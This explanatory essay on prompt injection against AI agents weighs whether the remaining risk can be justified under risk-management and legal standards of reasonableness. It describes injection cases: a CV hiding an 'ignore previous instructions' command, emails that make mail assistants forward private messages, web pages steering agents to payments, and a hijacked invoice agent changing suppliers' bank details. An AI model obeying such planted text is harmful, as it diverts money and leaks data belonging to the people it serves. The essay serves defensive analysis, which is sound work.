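# Prompt Injection in AI Agents: Can the Remaining Risk Meet a Standard of Reasonable Control?

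## Prompt injection in AI agents and why some risk remains

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will process, and the model follows them even though the attacker has no authority over it. The term dates from 2022. The attack matters most for AI agents, which are models connected to tools, because an agent can send mail, change records or move money, while a model that only writes text can at worst write the wrong text. No known defence removes the risk entirely. Companies are deploying agents anyway, so someone at each company has to decide how much risk to accept and defend that decision to people who were not involved in it.

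### How an outsider's text reaches the model

An AI agent runs a model in a loop. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an agent in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as software that prompts a model, processes the output (often a request to call a function with certain inputs) and puts the result into the next prompt. If an employee asks an agent to summarise the day's mail, the first prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, followed by the employee's request. The model outputs a call to the mail tool, ordinary software runs the call, and the text of the emails goes into the second prompt after the earlier text. That prompt now contains the words of the developer, the employee and any number of strangers, and the model's next action depends on all of it.

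David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruitment system in his December 2025 blog post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The system instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then adds each candidate's CV to the prompt. One candidate has hidden text in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction, even though the candidate has no login or direct access to the system.

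This is *indirect* prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a file. In *direct* injection, the attacker is the user. NIST notes that the user is often the victim of indirect injection. For example, a malicious email can make a mail assistant forward private messages to the attacker or send copies of the email to everyone in the contact list. Attackers have moved past demonstrations. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The definitions are also under revision. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its taxonomy that concentrates on attacks on agents, which it now calls "Agentic SI Systems", where SI stands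 for super intelligence. Comments on the draft close on December 18, 2026.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which is an attempt to get past the restrictions that a developer has placed on a model's output. Willison (2024), who coined the term prompt injection, complained about the confusion. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, from maxime.sh, quotes his test, under which an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text. NIST distinguishes the two less sharply, since it counts jailbreaks among direct attacks and notes that an indirect injection can use jailbreaking techniques. The difference matters to an agent's owner because training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little against an injection. The planted request need not look dangerous, and could be a sentence that an honest supplier might write, such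 as "Please update our account number."

### Why databases have a full fix

Prompt injection took its name from an older attack. SQL is the language in which programs put questions to databases, and SQL injection has been around for nearly 30 years. Suppose a supplier portal asks visitors for a name and builds its query by pasting the answer between quotation marks:

`SELECT amount FROM invoices WHERE supplier = 'tom'`

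A visitor who types `tom' OR '1'='1` in place of a name turns the query into this:

`SELECT amount FROM invoices WHERE supplier = 'tom' OR '1'='1'`

The visitor's quotation mark closes the name early, so the database treats the rest as another condition. Since 1 always equals 1, every row meets that condition, and the visitor sees everybody's invoices.

The remedy is the parameterised query. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, from a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, tells developers to define all of the SQL first, with a placeholder where the input will go:

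`SELECT amount FROM invoices WHERE supplier = ?`

The visitor's text arrives separately, after the structure of the command is fixed, and can only fill the placeholder. The same trick now makes the database search for a supplier whose name is the entire string, and it finds none. This defence works without recognising an attack. A few parts of a query (table names, column names and sort order) cannot take a placeholder. For those, OWASP advises redesigning the query or checking the input against a list of permitted values. A reviewer can find these exceptions by reading the code.

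The fix works only where developers apply it. MySQL, a widely used database, has offered it since 2004, according to CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024). The two US agencies issued that alert because attackers had just exploited the flaw in a file-transfer product, affecting thousands of organisations. MITRE's yearly ranking, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), still put SQL injection second. A complete fix therefore does not eliminate an attack, but it gives a reviewer something definite to check. It also settles who is to blame after a breach, since anyone can point to the line where the query should have had a placeholder.

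### Why a language model has no such boundary

A language model never fixes the structure of a command before the data arrive. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each into a list of numbers, and computes from the whole sequence how likely every possible next token is. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. The word "pay" starts out as the same list of numbers whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. The model both carries out instructions and summarises documents by predicting further text, which is why David C writes that inside a model there is only ever "next token".

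Developers label the parts of a prompt with role tags, which the provider's software inserts. The tags distinguish the user's text from a tool's output, and providers train models to give the two different authority. But the model learns from examples how much weight to give each tag, and no separate mechanism enforces it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

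Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how far role tags fall short of determining which role a model perceives text as having. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the trace left by the tag itself. They then wrapped text written in the style of a user in the tag for tool output, as happens when an agent fetches a planted instruction. If the tags had determined how the model perceived the text, the classifier would have identified it as tool output nearly every time. Instead, it put the probability of "user" at 76 to 88 per cent, depending on the model, and that of "tool" never above 20 per cent. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file,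 the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the planted command registered least as user text to 70 per cent where it registered most. The classifiers covered four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so this is good evidence about the mechanism but weak evidence about how often attacks exploiting it would succeed against the largest current models.

Two theoretical papers of 2026 try to show that the gap cannot close. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider a model that processes trusted and untrusted text through the same internal representations, and whose own output decides such things as whether to call a tool. Imagine a detector that looks at one of these representations and guesses whether its source was trusted. If both sources are equally common, the best possible detector errs at the rate

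error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of representations) to 1 (the two never overlap). Any overlap leaves some error. For single tokens overlap is certain, as with the word "pay". For the deeper representations, into which the model has mixed the surrounding context, Pant and colleagues assume overlap and do not prove it, and that is where a better model would have room to improve. The property whose guarantee they rule out is also narrower than immunity to injection. It demands that the model's decisions about tools not change with irrelevant differences in how someone has encoded a request. A model that obeyed every planted instruction in every encoding would satisfy it.

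*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) analyses filters that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. It treats prompts as points in a connected space and calls a prompt safe if the model's misbehaviour on it stays below a threshold. If a filter varies continuously and leaves every safe prompt unchanged, it must also leave some prompt exactly on the threshold unchanged. Under further conditions, a whole region of prompts beyond the threshold remains unsafe after filtering. These limits don't apply to a filter that alters some safe prompts, or one whose output changes abruptly, as when it rejects a message outright. But to reject all the unsafe messages and no others, a filter would still have to tell them apart without error, which is the original difficulty.

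### The inherently confusable deputy

Security engineers call a privileged program a confused deputy if someone without its privileges can trick it into acting for them. In ordinary software, engineers can fix this flaw, typically by making the program check on whose behalf it is acting. David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" for which no such fix exists. Any check the model performs relies on its reading of a prompt that the attacker partly wrote. Blocking known bad phrases does not help much either, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

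His advice takes the confusion as given. Designers should assume that an attacker may gain control of the agent's output, and should judge the impact by the worst the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Most of the protection then has to come from deterministic controls, which are rules that ordinary software enforces outside the model. Some tasks may not suit a model at all.

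His central claim is that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way developers can mitigate SQL injection. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, similarly called it "a frontier, unsolved security problem" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Prompt injection*). Eight months later, Ariel Fogel of OWASP still called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

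The argument is strong against anyone who claims that the model alone can guarantee protection, but it sets no minimum success rate for attacks. In the formula above, a total variation distance of 0.9999 would satisfy the theorem and leave a detector wrong once in 20,000 cases. Tests have also found very low success rates. Willison (2026) describes a commissioned test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against a coding agent, and a public challenge in which about 6,000 emailed attempts failed to extract a secret from an assistant. He adds that these results give no assurance that a more sophisticated attacker would fail.

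The argument also does not cover the software around the model. Pant and colleagues explicitly exclude systems in which an external mechanism decides whether a tool may run. For example, a payment limit in the banking software holds whatever the model outputs, as long as the agent cannot change the limit.

### The invoice agent and the risk that remains

A hypothetical company uses an invoice agent to handle email from its suppliers. The agent reads 200,000 emails a year, or about 550 a day. It looks up invoices in the company's records, proposes payments, and can edit the suppliers' bank details on file. Anyone who knows the agent's email address can send it text for free and try again with different wording.

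Under David C's rule, we can judge the danger by imagining that outsider using the agent's tools. He could look up what the company owes and to whom. He could propose a payment for work that nobody did, but someone would still have to approve it. Editing bank details is worse. He could replace a genuine supplier's account number with his own and wait for the next invoice. That invoice would be real and the amount correct, so the person approving the payment would have no reason to hesitate, and the money would go to the attacker. If a single email led the agent to change the details of many suppliers, the losses would continue until one of them asked why it had not been paid.

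Auditors use *inherent risk* for the risk before any safeguards and *residual risk* for the risk that remains after them. A *control* is a measure that lowers either the likelihood of the harm or its impact. Training a model to ignore planted instructions lowers the likelihood that an attacker hijacks the invoice agent. Holding every change of bank details until an employee has phoned the supplier on a number already on file does not prevent the hijacking, but it stops most of the damage. The model's trained resistance belongs among the controls, even though it comes with the product, because the vendor can alter it with any update. A company that counts it as part of the inherent risk will have nobody responsible for showing that it still works.

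The company could bring the residual risk from the bank details close to zero by removing the agent's ability to edit them, but someone would then have to make the edits by hand. If the agent keeps all or part of that ability, even behind controls, some risk remains, and an auditor or regulator may ask the company to justify it. How much risk could the auditor or regulator accept, and what evidence would they need?

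## When a remaining risk is acceptable, and who may accept it

Companies had to decide how much risk to accept long before they used AI agents, and standards bodies have defined terms for it. ISO Guide 73, as quoted by the compliance software vendor ZenGRC, defines *risk appetite* as the amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to pursue or retain. The same guide defines *risk tolerance* as the readiness to bear the risk left after treatment. These two definitions are hard to tell apart in practice. The 2009 edition of ISO 31000, the main international standard on risk management, defined neither term (Wolters Kluwer, 2021).

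In NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025; ERM stands for enterprise risk management), senior leaders state a risk appetite in broad terms, and managers turn it into risk tolerances specific enough to check. In one of NIST's examples, a retailer wants to minimise disruption to the websites its customers use, and tolerates outages of up to four hours for no more than 5 per cent of customers. In another, a university tolerates the loss or theft of up to 10 per cent of its students' laptops, but only if it forbids storing sensitive information on them. Without that ban, 10 per cent would be far too high. The company with the invoice agent might likewise have an appetite for some payment errors in return for faster processing, and a tolerance of £40,000 a year, on average, in payments diverted to criminals.

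Guide 73 defines *risk acceptance* as an "informed decision to take a particular risk", and accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review, according to the dictionary of SNIA, a data-storage trade association. A manager who signs off without knowing what a hijacked agent could do has not made an informed decision, and so has not accepted the risk in this sense.

### Who may sign

ISO/IEC 27001 is the standard that auditors use to certify a company's management of information security. Its current edition (ISO, 2022) requires an organisation to set criteria for accepting risk, identify an owner for each risk, and obtain the owners' acceptance of the residual risks. ISO's *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of a newer vocabulary, defines a risk owner as someone with the accountability and authority to manage the risk. But the organisation writes its own acceptance criteria, so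 a company could satisfy these clauses by faithfully applying lax ones. A certificate is therefore better evidence that a process exists than that the remaining risk is small.

US federal agencies follow a stricter rule about who may accept a risk. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, only a senior manager called the authorising official can accept a system's risk. A representative may help with the analysis, but the official cannot delegate the acceptance and cannot also be the system's owner. The decision comes with conditions and an expiry date. The agency may drop the expiry date only if its continuous monitoring is good enough to support regular review.

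A private company doesn't have to copy this arrangement, but the reasons for it also apply to the invoice agent. The finance director is a better choice to accept the risk than the head of accounts payable, who has an obvious interest in calling it small because the agent saves their team time. The model's vendor cannot accept the risk on the company's behalf. If a security engineer signs because nobody else will, the signature only records the engineer's opinion of the risk.

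A risk is *accepted* when someone with authority signs for it, but the signature does not make it *acceptable*, and outsiders can also judge whether it is. If the finance director signs for an agent that can redirect every supplier's payments unchecked, the company has accepted a risk that a competent reviewer would reject. Conversely, an employee who installs a tool to summarise public web pages may be running an acceptable risk that nobody with authority has accepted.

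### The "reasonably practicable" test

British workplace safety law has a test of acceptability that does not depend on the company's own criteria. Employers must reduce many risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), concerned whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of a road in the mine. The Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can refuse a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them. *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Health and Safety Executive's guide for its staff, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1m to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending £1m to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

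Under an ordinary cost-benefit rule, a company adopts a precaution if the benefit exceeds the cost. Under ALARP, it must adopt the precaution unless the cost exceeds the benefit by a gross margin. The negligence formula used in American courts has no such bias towards safety. There is no fixed number for "gross", but HSE says in more detailed guidance that the margin should grow with the risk. HSE also refuses to consider whether a particular company can afford the precaution, and warns that even a universal industry practice may not be good enough. Where a new technology has no recognised good practice, HSE expects companies to follow existing good practice as far as it goes, then work from first principles to compare any further precautions with the risk.

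Nobody obliges a company to apply this test to invoice fraud, but trying it shows how it works. Suppose that 200 of the invoice agent's 200,000 yearly emails carry an injection, that one in 100 of these succeeds, and that each success diverts a £20,000 invoice. (All these figures are invented.) The expected loss is

200 × 0.01 × £20,000 = £40,000 a year

Phoning suppliers before changing their bank details might cost £10,000 a year in staff time and stop 19 frauds in 20. That saves £38,000, so any sensible rule would require it. Having a second employee repeat the call might cost another £4,000 and halve the remaining £2,000 in losses. The second call fails an ordinary cost-benefit test because it costs four times what it saves. Under ALARP, the company would have to argue that four to one is a gross disproportion, and it might lose. Withdrawing the agent and paying people to read all the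 email might cost £100,000 a year to avert the last £1,000 in losses, and the company would probably succeed in arguing that this is grossly disproportionate.

The trade magazine SHP reported that Lord Mance attacked the gross-disproportion rule in his lead judgment in *Baker*, an appeal under the older Factories Act. HSE still tells its inspectors to use the rule.

### The argument from card fraud

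Someone who wants to deploy the invoice agent could argue like this:

1. No security regime demands zero risk.
2. Society already tolerates card fraud and phishing, with a known remainder of losses.
3. Controls can bring the expected loss from prompt injection into a similar range.
4. So an organisation can accept the risk of prompt injection too.

Security regimes do tolerate some remaining risk, but that does not show they would tolerate the risk from prompt injection. NIST tells authorising officials that some residual risk remains whatever they do. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of NIST's framework for AI, adds that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because it wastes resources that could go to the worst risks. HSE tells its staff to expect that harm will sometimes occur even when a company has done everything reasonably practicable. But both bodies also allow for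 refusing a risk. NIST says an organisation must avoid an unacceptable risk that it cannot treat cost-effectively, if necessary by redesigning the system. It also says that deployment of an AI system should stop while catastrophic risks are present, until someone can manage them.

For card fraud, the remainder is known in detail. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, puts losses on UK-issued cards at £594.9m in 2025, across 3.78 million cases, or about 5.7p for every £100 spent. Across cards, cheques and remote banking, banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take without the account holder's authorisation. They could stop more by declining more payments, but they would also decline more payments from honest customers. The remainder is less well known for phishing, which is harder to count because its proceeds are spread across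 other categories. For example, a criminal who tricks someone into revealing a one-time passcode may then use it to commit card fraud.

If the company pays its suppliers £70m a year, the invoice agent's expected loss of £40,000 equals the card figure of 5.7p per £100, and phoning suppliers would cut it to a twentieth. The company would face some risk even without the agent, because a criminal can email a clerk and ask him to update an account number. UK Finance recorded £41.3m of losses in 2025 from invoice and mandate scams, a category that includes this fraud. A fair assessment would count only the losses that the agent adds to those the clerk would have let through.

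The argument is reasonable, but its weak point is the claim about expected loss. That claim depends on numbers that few companies have, and it assumes that average loss is the right thing to compare.

### Whether the comparison holds

Attackers adapt, so a measured attack success rate may be wrong within months. *Controls for agentic systems*, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, warns that filters trained on past attacks may not recognise new ones. The usual reply is that fraudsters adapt too, and card fraud figures support it. After banks introduced one-time passcodes, criminals learned to talk customers into revealing them. There were 44 per cent more cases of card fraud in 2025 than in 2018, but total losses were 11 per cent lower. The average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025.

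That should encourage a company that limits what each hijack can take, but it does little to justify relying on a measured success rate. From 2016 to 2025, card fraud's share of spending never rose by more than 20 per cent in a year. The success rate of injection can change much faster, as the range from 2 to 70 per cent in the role-confusion experiment suggests. An attacker can also rehearse in private against the same model until something works, which a phisher cannot do with the person he intends to deceive. And banks can learn from millions of confirmed cases a year, while a company that has recorded no hijacks may have suffered none or may have failed to notice them.

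When attackers adapt, losses also shift from one type of fraud to another. Invoice and mandate scams in Britain fell in 2025 to their lowest level since 2020. That year, losses rose 35 per cent, to £437m, from scams in which victims pay the intended payee for a sham deal, such as a fake investment. Checking that a name matches an account number can catch a redirected payment, but it does not protect someone who believes the investment is real. If the company blocks changes to bank details, attackers may turn to invoices for work that nobody did. Its finance director would have to reassess everything the agent can do, including the tools that attackers have so far ignored.

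A second difficulty is that one attack can work against many companies at once, because their agents may run on the same model or on different models that the same attack also works on. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 in 100 chance of losing £1m in a given year. If the attacks are independent, about ten companies will lose money in a typical year, and more than 20 will lose money in fewer than 1 year in 500. If a single attack works on either all of them or none, there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that all 1,000 companies lose £1m, and otherwise none of them loses anything. The average loss is £10m a year in both cases. An insurer holding £20m could pay the claims from independent attacks in almost any year, but a shared attack would bankrupt it.

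Card issuers face shared failures too, since a thief who steals one retailer's records may obtain thousands of card numbers. They respond by sharing information. In 2025, UK Finance's intelligence unit returned 2.77 million compromised card numbers to the banks that had issued them, so that the banks could act before criminals used the numbers. A model provider could similarly send a fix to all its customers at once, which would help if somebody noticed the attack quickly. But a changed account number may go unnoticed until a supplier asks why it hasn't been paid, and by then the same email may have reached every company the attacker targeted.

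Card fraud is also easier to tolerate because banks refund almost all victims, so much of the cost of weak controls falls on the industry that chose them. Nothing guarantees this for prompt injection. If a hijacked agent leaks a supplier's bank details, the supplier is harmed by a decision it had no part in. For this reason, NIST's authorising official has to consider risks to individuals and other organisations, and HSE counts risks to the public as well as to employees.

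A company can reply that it will compensate anyone it harms, and this can work for financial losses. British rules require payment firms to reimburse many people whom criminals have tricked into sending money, and in the first year victims recovered 88 per cent of the losses the rules covered. But the duty to pay has to exist before the loss occurs. UK Finance complains that 66 per cent of these scams begin online, while the technology companies involved have no duty to reimburse anyone. UK Finance has an interest in making this complaint because it represents the banks that do pay, but the incentive it describes is real. A company could easily accept an injection risk if the losses would fall mainly on its suppliers. Compensation is also a poor remedy for some harms, such as the publication of someone's medical history.

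The last objection concerns rare disasters. Two hijacks a year at £20,000 each average £40,000 a year, and so does one £2m hijack every 50 years, but the £2m loss might close the company. HSE makes a similar distinction with deaths, giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once because it considers society more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each.

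Defenders of acceptance answer that companies can cap or insure their losses. A payment limit in the banking software would cap how much a hijacked agent can take, and NIST lists insurance as one way to share the remaining risk. The cap is the best of the replies, because it also helps against attackers who adapt and reduces what a shared attack costs each company. Insurance is weaker because a shared attack would produce all the claims at once. Both work best where the harm is financial, since neither prevents harm such as a wrong dose of medicine.

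### Three agents with the same attack success rate

Suppose that a test finds the same attack success rate, 1 per cent of attempts, for three agents. One summarises public web pages, one is the invoice agent, and one changes medication orders in a hospital. If the harm is financial and an average is good enough, the highest tolerable rate is

tolerated yearly loss ÷ (attempts per year × loss per success)

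The table applies this formula to three versions of the invoice agent, with a tolerated loss of £40,000 a year. All the inputs are again invented.

| Agent | Attempts a year | Loss per success | Expected result at 1 per cent | Highest tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser of public pages | 10,000 | £5 | £500 a year | 80 per cent |
| Invoice agent, one supplier changed per hijack | 200 | £20,000 | £40,000 a year | 1 per cent |
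| Invoice agent, with a phone check that stops 19 changes in 20 | 200 | £1,000 | £2,000 a year | 20 per cent |
| Invoice agent, 50 suppliers changed per hijack | 200 | £1m | £2m a year | 0.02 per cent |
| Hospital medication agent | 20 | Injury or death of a patient | One hijack every five years | See below |

The summariser can only fetch public pages and display text. A hijack produces a misleading summary, which wastes a few minutes of someone's time. Considering that harm alone, its owner could tolerate almost any rate of hijacking, although people would stop using a summariser that attackers fooled 80 per cent of the time. The stakes are low because the agent can do so little. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), the paper behind GovTech's controls, argues that an agent with more capabilities is inherently riskier and needs stricter controls.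 If an employee connects the summariser to his mailbox, an attacker could try to use an injection on a web page to send out his private messages, and whoever accepted the original risk has not accepted that one. The record of acceptance should therefore list the agent's tools, and the acceptance should lapse when they change.

For the invoice agent, the highest tolerable rate of successful attacks ranges from 0.02 to 20 per cent with the same model, depending on how many suppliers' details a hijacked agent can change and whether anyone phones the suppliers first. The company therefore cannot judge whether its risk is acceptable from a vendor's assurance that the model resists 99 per cent of attacks. It also has to estimate the other inputs, and it knows least about the number of attempts, because attackers choose it. That number will rise once criminals learn that attacks on the agent are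 profitable.

The hospital could fill in its own row by converting safety risks into money, as HSE does in cost-benefit analysis. But it would be wrong to use the average harm from ordinary prescribing mistakes, because an attacker may choose the patient and the dose. The patient has also not accepted the risk, and may not know that the agent exists.

The answer is clearer under the reasonably practicable test. The hospital could let the agent prepare changes and require a doctor or pharmacist to confirm each one. Confirming would take staff some minutes per order, which the hospital could hardly call grossly disproportionate to a patient's death. While that precaution is available, an agent that changes orders on its own is unacceptable if 1 per cent of attacks succeed, and probably still unacceptable if a better model reduces that to 0.01 per cent.

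Some risk would remain even then, because a tired doctor can approve a bad order. To judge that risk, the hospital would need to know how often dangerous orders get through without the agent. NIST calls this a human baseline and says it is hard to establish, because AI systems carry out tasks differently from people. If using the agent with doctors confirming its orders is at least as safe as current practice, the hospital could reasonably accept the remaining risk. If the hospital cannot spare anyone to check the orders, it should not let the agent change them.

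NIST prescribes no level of tolerable risk for AI systems because it considers acceptable risk highly dependent on context and use. To defend its decision, an organisation therefore has to show how it estimated the likely loss from the attack success rate, who would bear that loss, and which further precautions it rejected as too costly.

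## Reasonable security as a legal standard

An organisation usually has to defend its decision after something has gone wrong, when a victim sues or a regulator investigates. By then everyone knows which precaution would have helped. Courts and regulators are meant to correct for this by judging whether the security was reasonable, or appropriate, given what the organisation could have known beforehand. None of the main standards in American or EU law requires perfect security, with the possible exception of one EU rule on software products. The standards differ mostly in who has to prove what.

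### The negligence formula

The best-known formula for negligence comes from the Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about an accident in New York harbour. In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted the ropes holding a row of barges to a pier, and soon afterwards six barges drifted away. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her hull. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking because her attendant had gone ashore the evening before and had not come back. She sank with her cargo. The court had to decide whether her owner was partly to blame for leaving her unattended.

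Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

B < P × L

Suppose that the invoice agent can change any number of suppliers' bank details in a day, and that there is a 1 in 100 chance each year of a hijack that changes 50 of them and costs £1m. A rule in the supplier database that allows only one change a day would hold the loss to £20,000. The rule costs £3,000 a year, mostly because honest changes have to wait. It would save

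0.01 × (£1,000,000 − £20,000) = £9,800 a year

Since £3,000 is less than £9,800, the company would be negligent to go without the rule. If the rule cost £15,000 a year, the company could reasonably do without it.

This calculation counts only the loss that the rule would prevent, and Hand applied the same limit in his judgment. An attendant could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, so the *Anna C*'s owner could recover in full for the collision. But an attendant would have noticed the leak and called for help, so the owner could recover only two thirds of the damage from the sinking. Similarly, a supplier whose money was misdirected gains little by proving that the company had no email filter if the attacker's message would have passed the filter anyway.

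Hand used the algebra to illustrate his reasoning and put no figures into it. He stressed that the probability varies with place and time, and is higher when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded. He also accepted that an attendant must be able to go ashore sometimes, and held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. Similarly, the probability of harm from an AI agent is higher after someone publishes an attack on the model it uses.

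*The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, an article in the California Law Review, objects to adding up burdens and losses across everyone affected. It proposes comparing people in pairs, starting with the person who bears the highest burden and the person who faces the highest expected loss. The choice of method could decide the case of the hospital's medication agent. If a confirmation step takes each of 10,000 staff a few minutes, the total burden might exceed the expected loss to the one patient whom an attacker chooses to harm. If they are compared as individuals, the patient has a stronger claim than any staff member. The article is proposing a way to read the law, and a company can't count on a court adopting either method. But a company that justifies a grave risk to a few people by small savings to many should expect this objection.

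### Common practice is not a full defence

A company whose agent has been hijacked will probably argue that its competitors run agents in the same way. The Second Circuit considered that defence in 1932, fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper* reprints the main parts of the judgment for an economics course. Two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York in March 1928 when a gale came up and two barges sank off New Jersey. Other tows had received a weather report and sheltered at the Delaware Breakwater. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* kept going because neither had a working radio receiver. The crews had brought their own sets aboard, which the owner neither supplied nor supervised.

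Only one shipping line routinely equipped its tugs with radios, so the owner could claim to have done what nearly everyone did. The court held the tugs liable anyway. It reasoned that common prudence is reasonable prudence in most cases, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A receiver was cheap, worked reasonably well if maintained, and would have picked up the warning.

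A company whose agent is hijacked by prompt injection could defend itself in two ways by saying that everyone has the same problem. It could argue that nobody knows how to build a model that cannot be hijacked. *The T.J. Hooper* doesn't weaken that argument, since no court can blame an owner for failing to carry a device that nobody has invented. The company could also argue that most companies let their agents edit bank details without a phone call to the supplier. This appeal to common practice is the defence that failed in 1932. The phone call is cheap and was possible long before AI agents existed, and some companies already make it. A company that makes the first argument therefore still has to explain why the software around the model did not contain the damage.

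### The American regulator

Victims can sue for negligence themselves. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also acts on behalf of consumers, under a 1914 law that now bans "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice can be unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. These conditions are not specific to computers, but the FTC began applying them to weak security in 2005. The vast majority of these cases have ended in settlement, as the Third Circuit (2015) noted in *FTC v. Wyndham*. As a result, the record consists mostly of FTC orders, with few rulings by judges.

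In *Wyndham*, hackers broke into a hotel company's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The company argued that nobody had told it which security practices the FTC required. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the court held that the company was entitled to fair notice only of the general standard, which calls for a cost-benefit analysis that considers the probability and expected size of the harm. This standard is very close to Hand's formula. A company therefore could not expect to avoid liability by arguing that the FTC has never published a rule on prompt injection.

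The Eleventh Circuit limited this power in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), a case about a medical laboratory. Against company policy, LabMD's billing manager had a file-sharing program on her computer, and she had set it to share her documents folder. For nearly a year, the folder contained a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. A security company downloaded the file, tried to sell LabMD its services, and gave the file to the FTC after LabMD refused. The FTC's administrative judge dismissed the case because he saw no proof that substantial injury had occurred or was likely. The Commission overruled him, holding that the disclosure was itself a harm to privacy and that exposing the file was likely to cause substantial injury. It ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme.

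The appeal court struck down the FTC's order because, it held, a command to be reasonable could not be enforced. It assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's negligent security was an unfair practice. The judges gave an example in which the FTC later accuses LabMD of leaving out some measure "x". Each side brings an equally qualified expert, and the two disagree about whether the measure was necessary. The judge cannot tell from the order which expert is right, and so cannot punish LabMD for disobeying it.

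Law professor Hartzog and a co-author (2018) argued that the *LabMD* ruling was quite narrow, and the FTC's later practice supports them. The agency has kept bringing cases, but DFRLab (2024) studied 47 of them and found that the orders became more specific after the ruling. The court's objection would apply to an order to "take reasonable steps against prompt injection", but not to an order to hold every change of bank details until an employee has phoned the supplier. A company's own policy would benefit from being equally specific, because a promise of reasonable protection gives the company's reviewers nothing to check either.

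### The empty bridge

A recent FTC case is a useful guide because the failure it describes resembles a hijacked agent. Illusory Systems, which traded as Nomad, ran a "bridge" that let people move cryptocurrency between networks, using programs that paid out automatically when they received a valid message. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc*, an update in June 2022 made the programs accept almost any message as valid. Hackers noticed on August 1. As the method became known, hundreds of near-identical transactions drained the bridge of about $186m within hours, and users lost more than $100m.

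The FTC based its complaint on Nomad's security practices, not on the existence of a bug. It alleged that Nomad had mostly tested its programs with valid messages ("happy-path" tests) although invalid ones were foreseeable. The company had no adequate system for spotting unusual transactions, and learned of the theft from a social media user whose screenshots its engineers at first suspected were fake. It had no "kill switch", so an engineer on a plane had to send pieces of code by chat to a colleague, and they shut the bridge down only after it was empty. Staff had asked for better testing and automatic cut-offs before the theft, and the FTC alleged that readily available, fairly cheap measures could have prevented or reduced the loss.

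The owner of an invoice agent could check it against each of these allegations. If the company has tested the agent only on emails from honest suppliers, it has tested only the happy path. If one email can change fifty account numbers without triggering an alert, the company depends on an outsider to report the problem. If someone must find the engineer who built the agent before it can be stopped, the delay may cost more than the original mistake.

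Nomad had also advertised that it was "secure... period", so the FTC separately charged it with deception. A company that promises customers an agent immune to prompt injection would risk the same charge, even if its controls were reasonable.

Nomad settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blockchain Firm Agrees to Pay Victims of Hack in FTC Settlement* (2025), so no judge ruled on them. The settlement the FTC proposed in December 2025 would require Nomad to fix the listed failures, return the recovered money and undergo an independent assessment every two years. The case is evidence of what the FTC considers unreasonable, but only when the harm is to consumers. It is therefore more relevant to a bank's customer assistant than to an agent that pays corporate suppliers.

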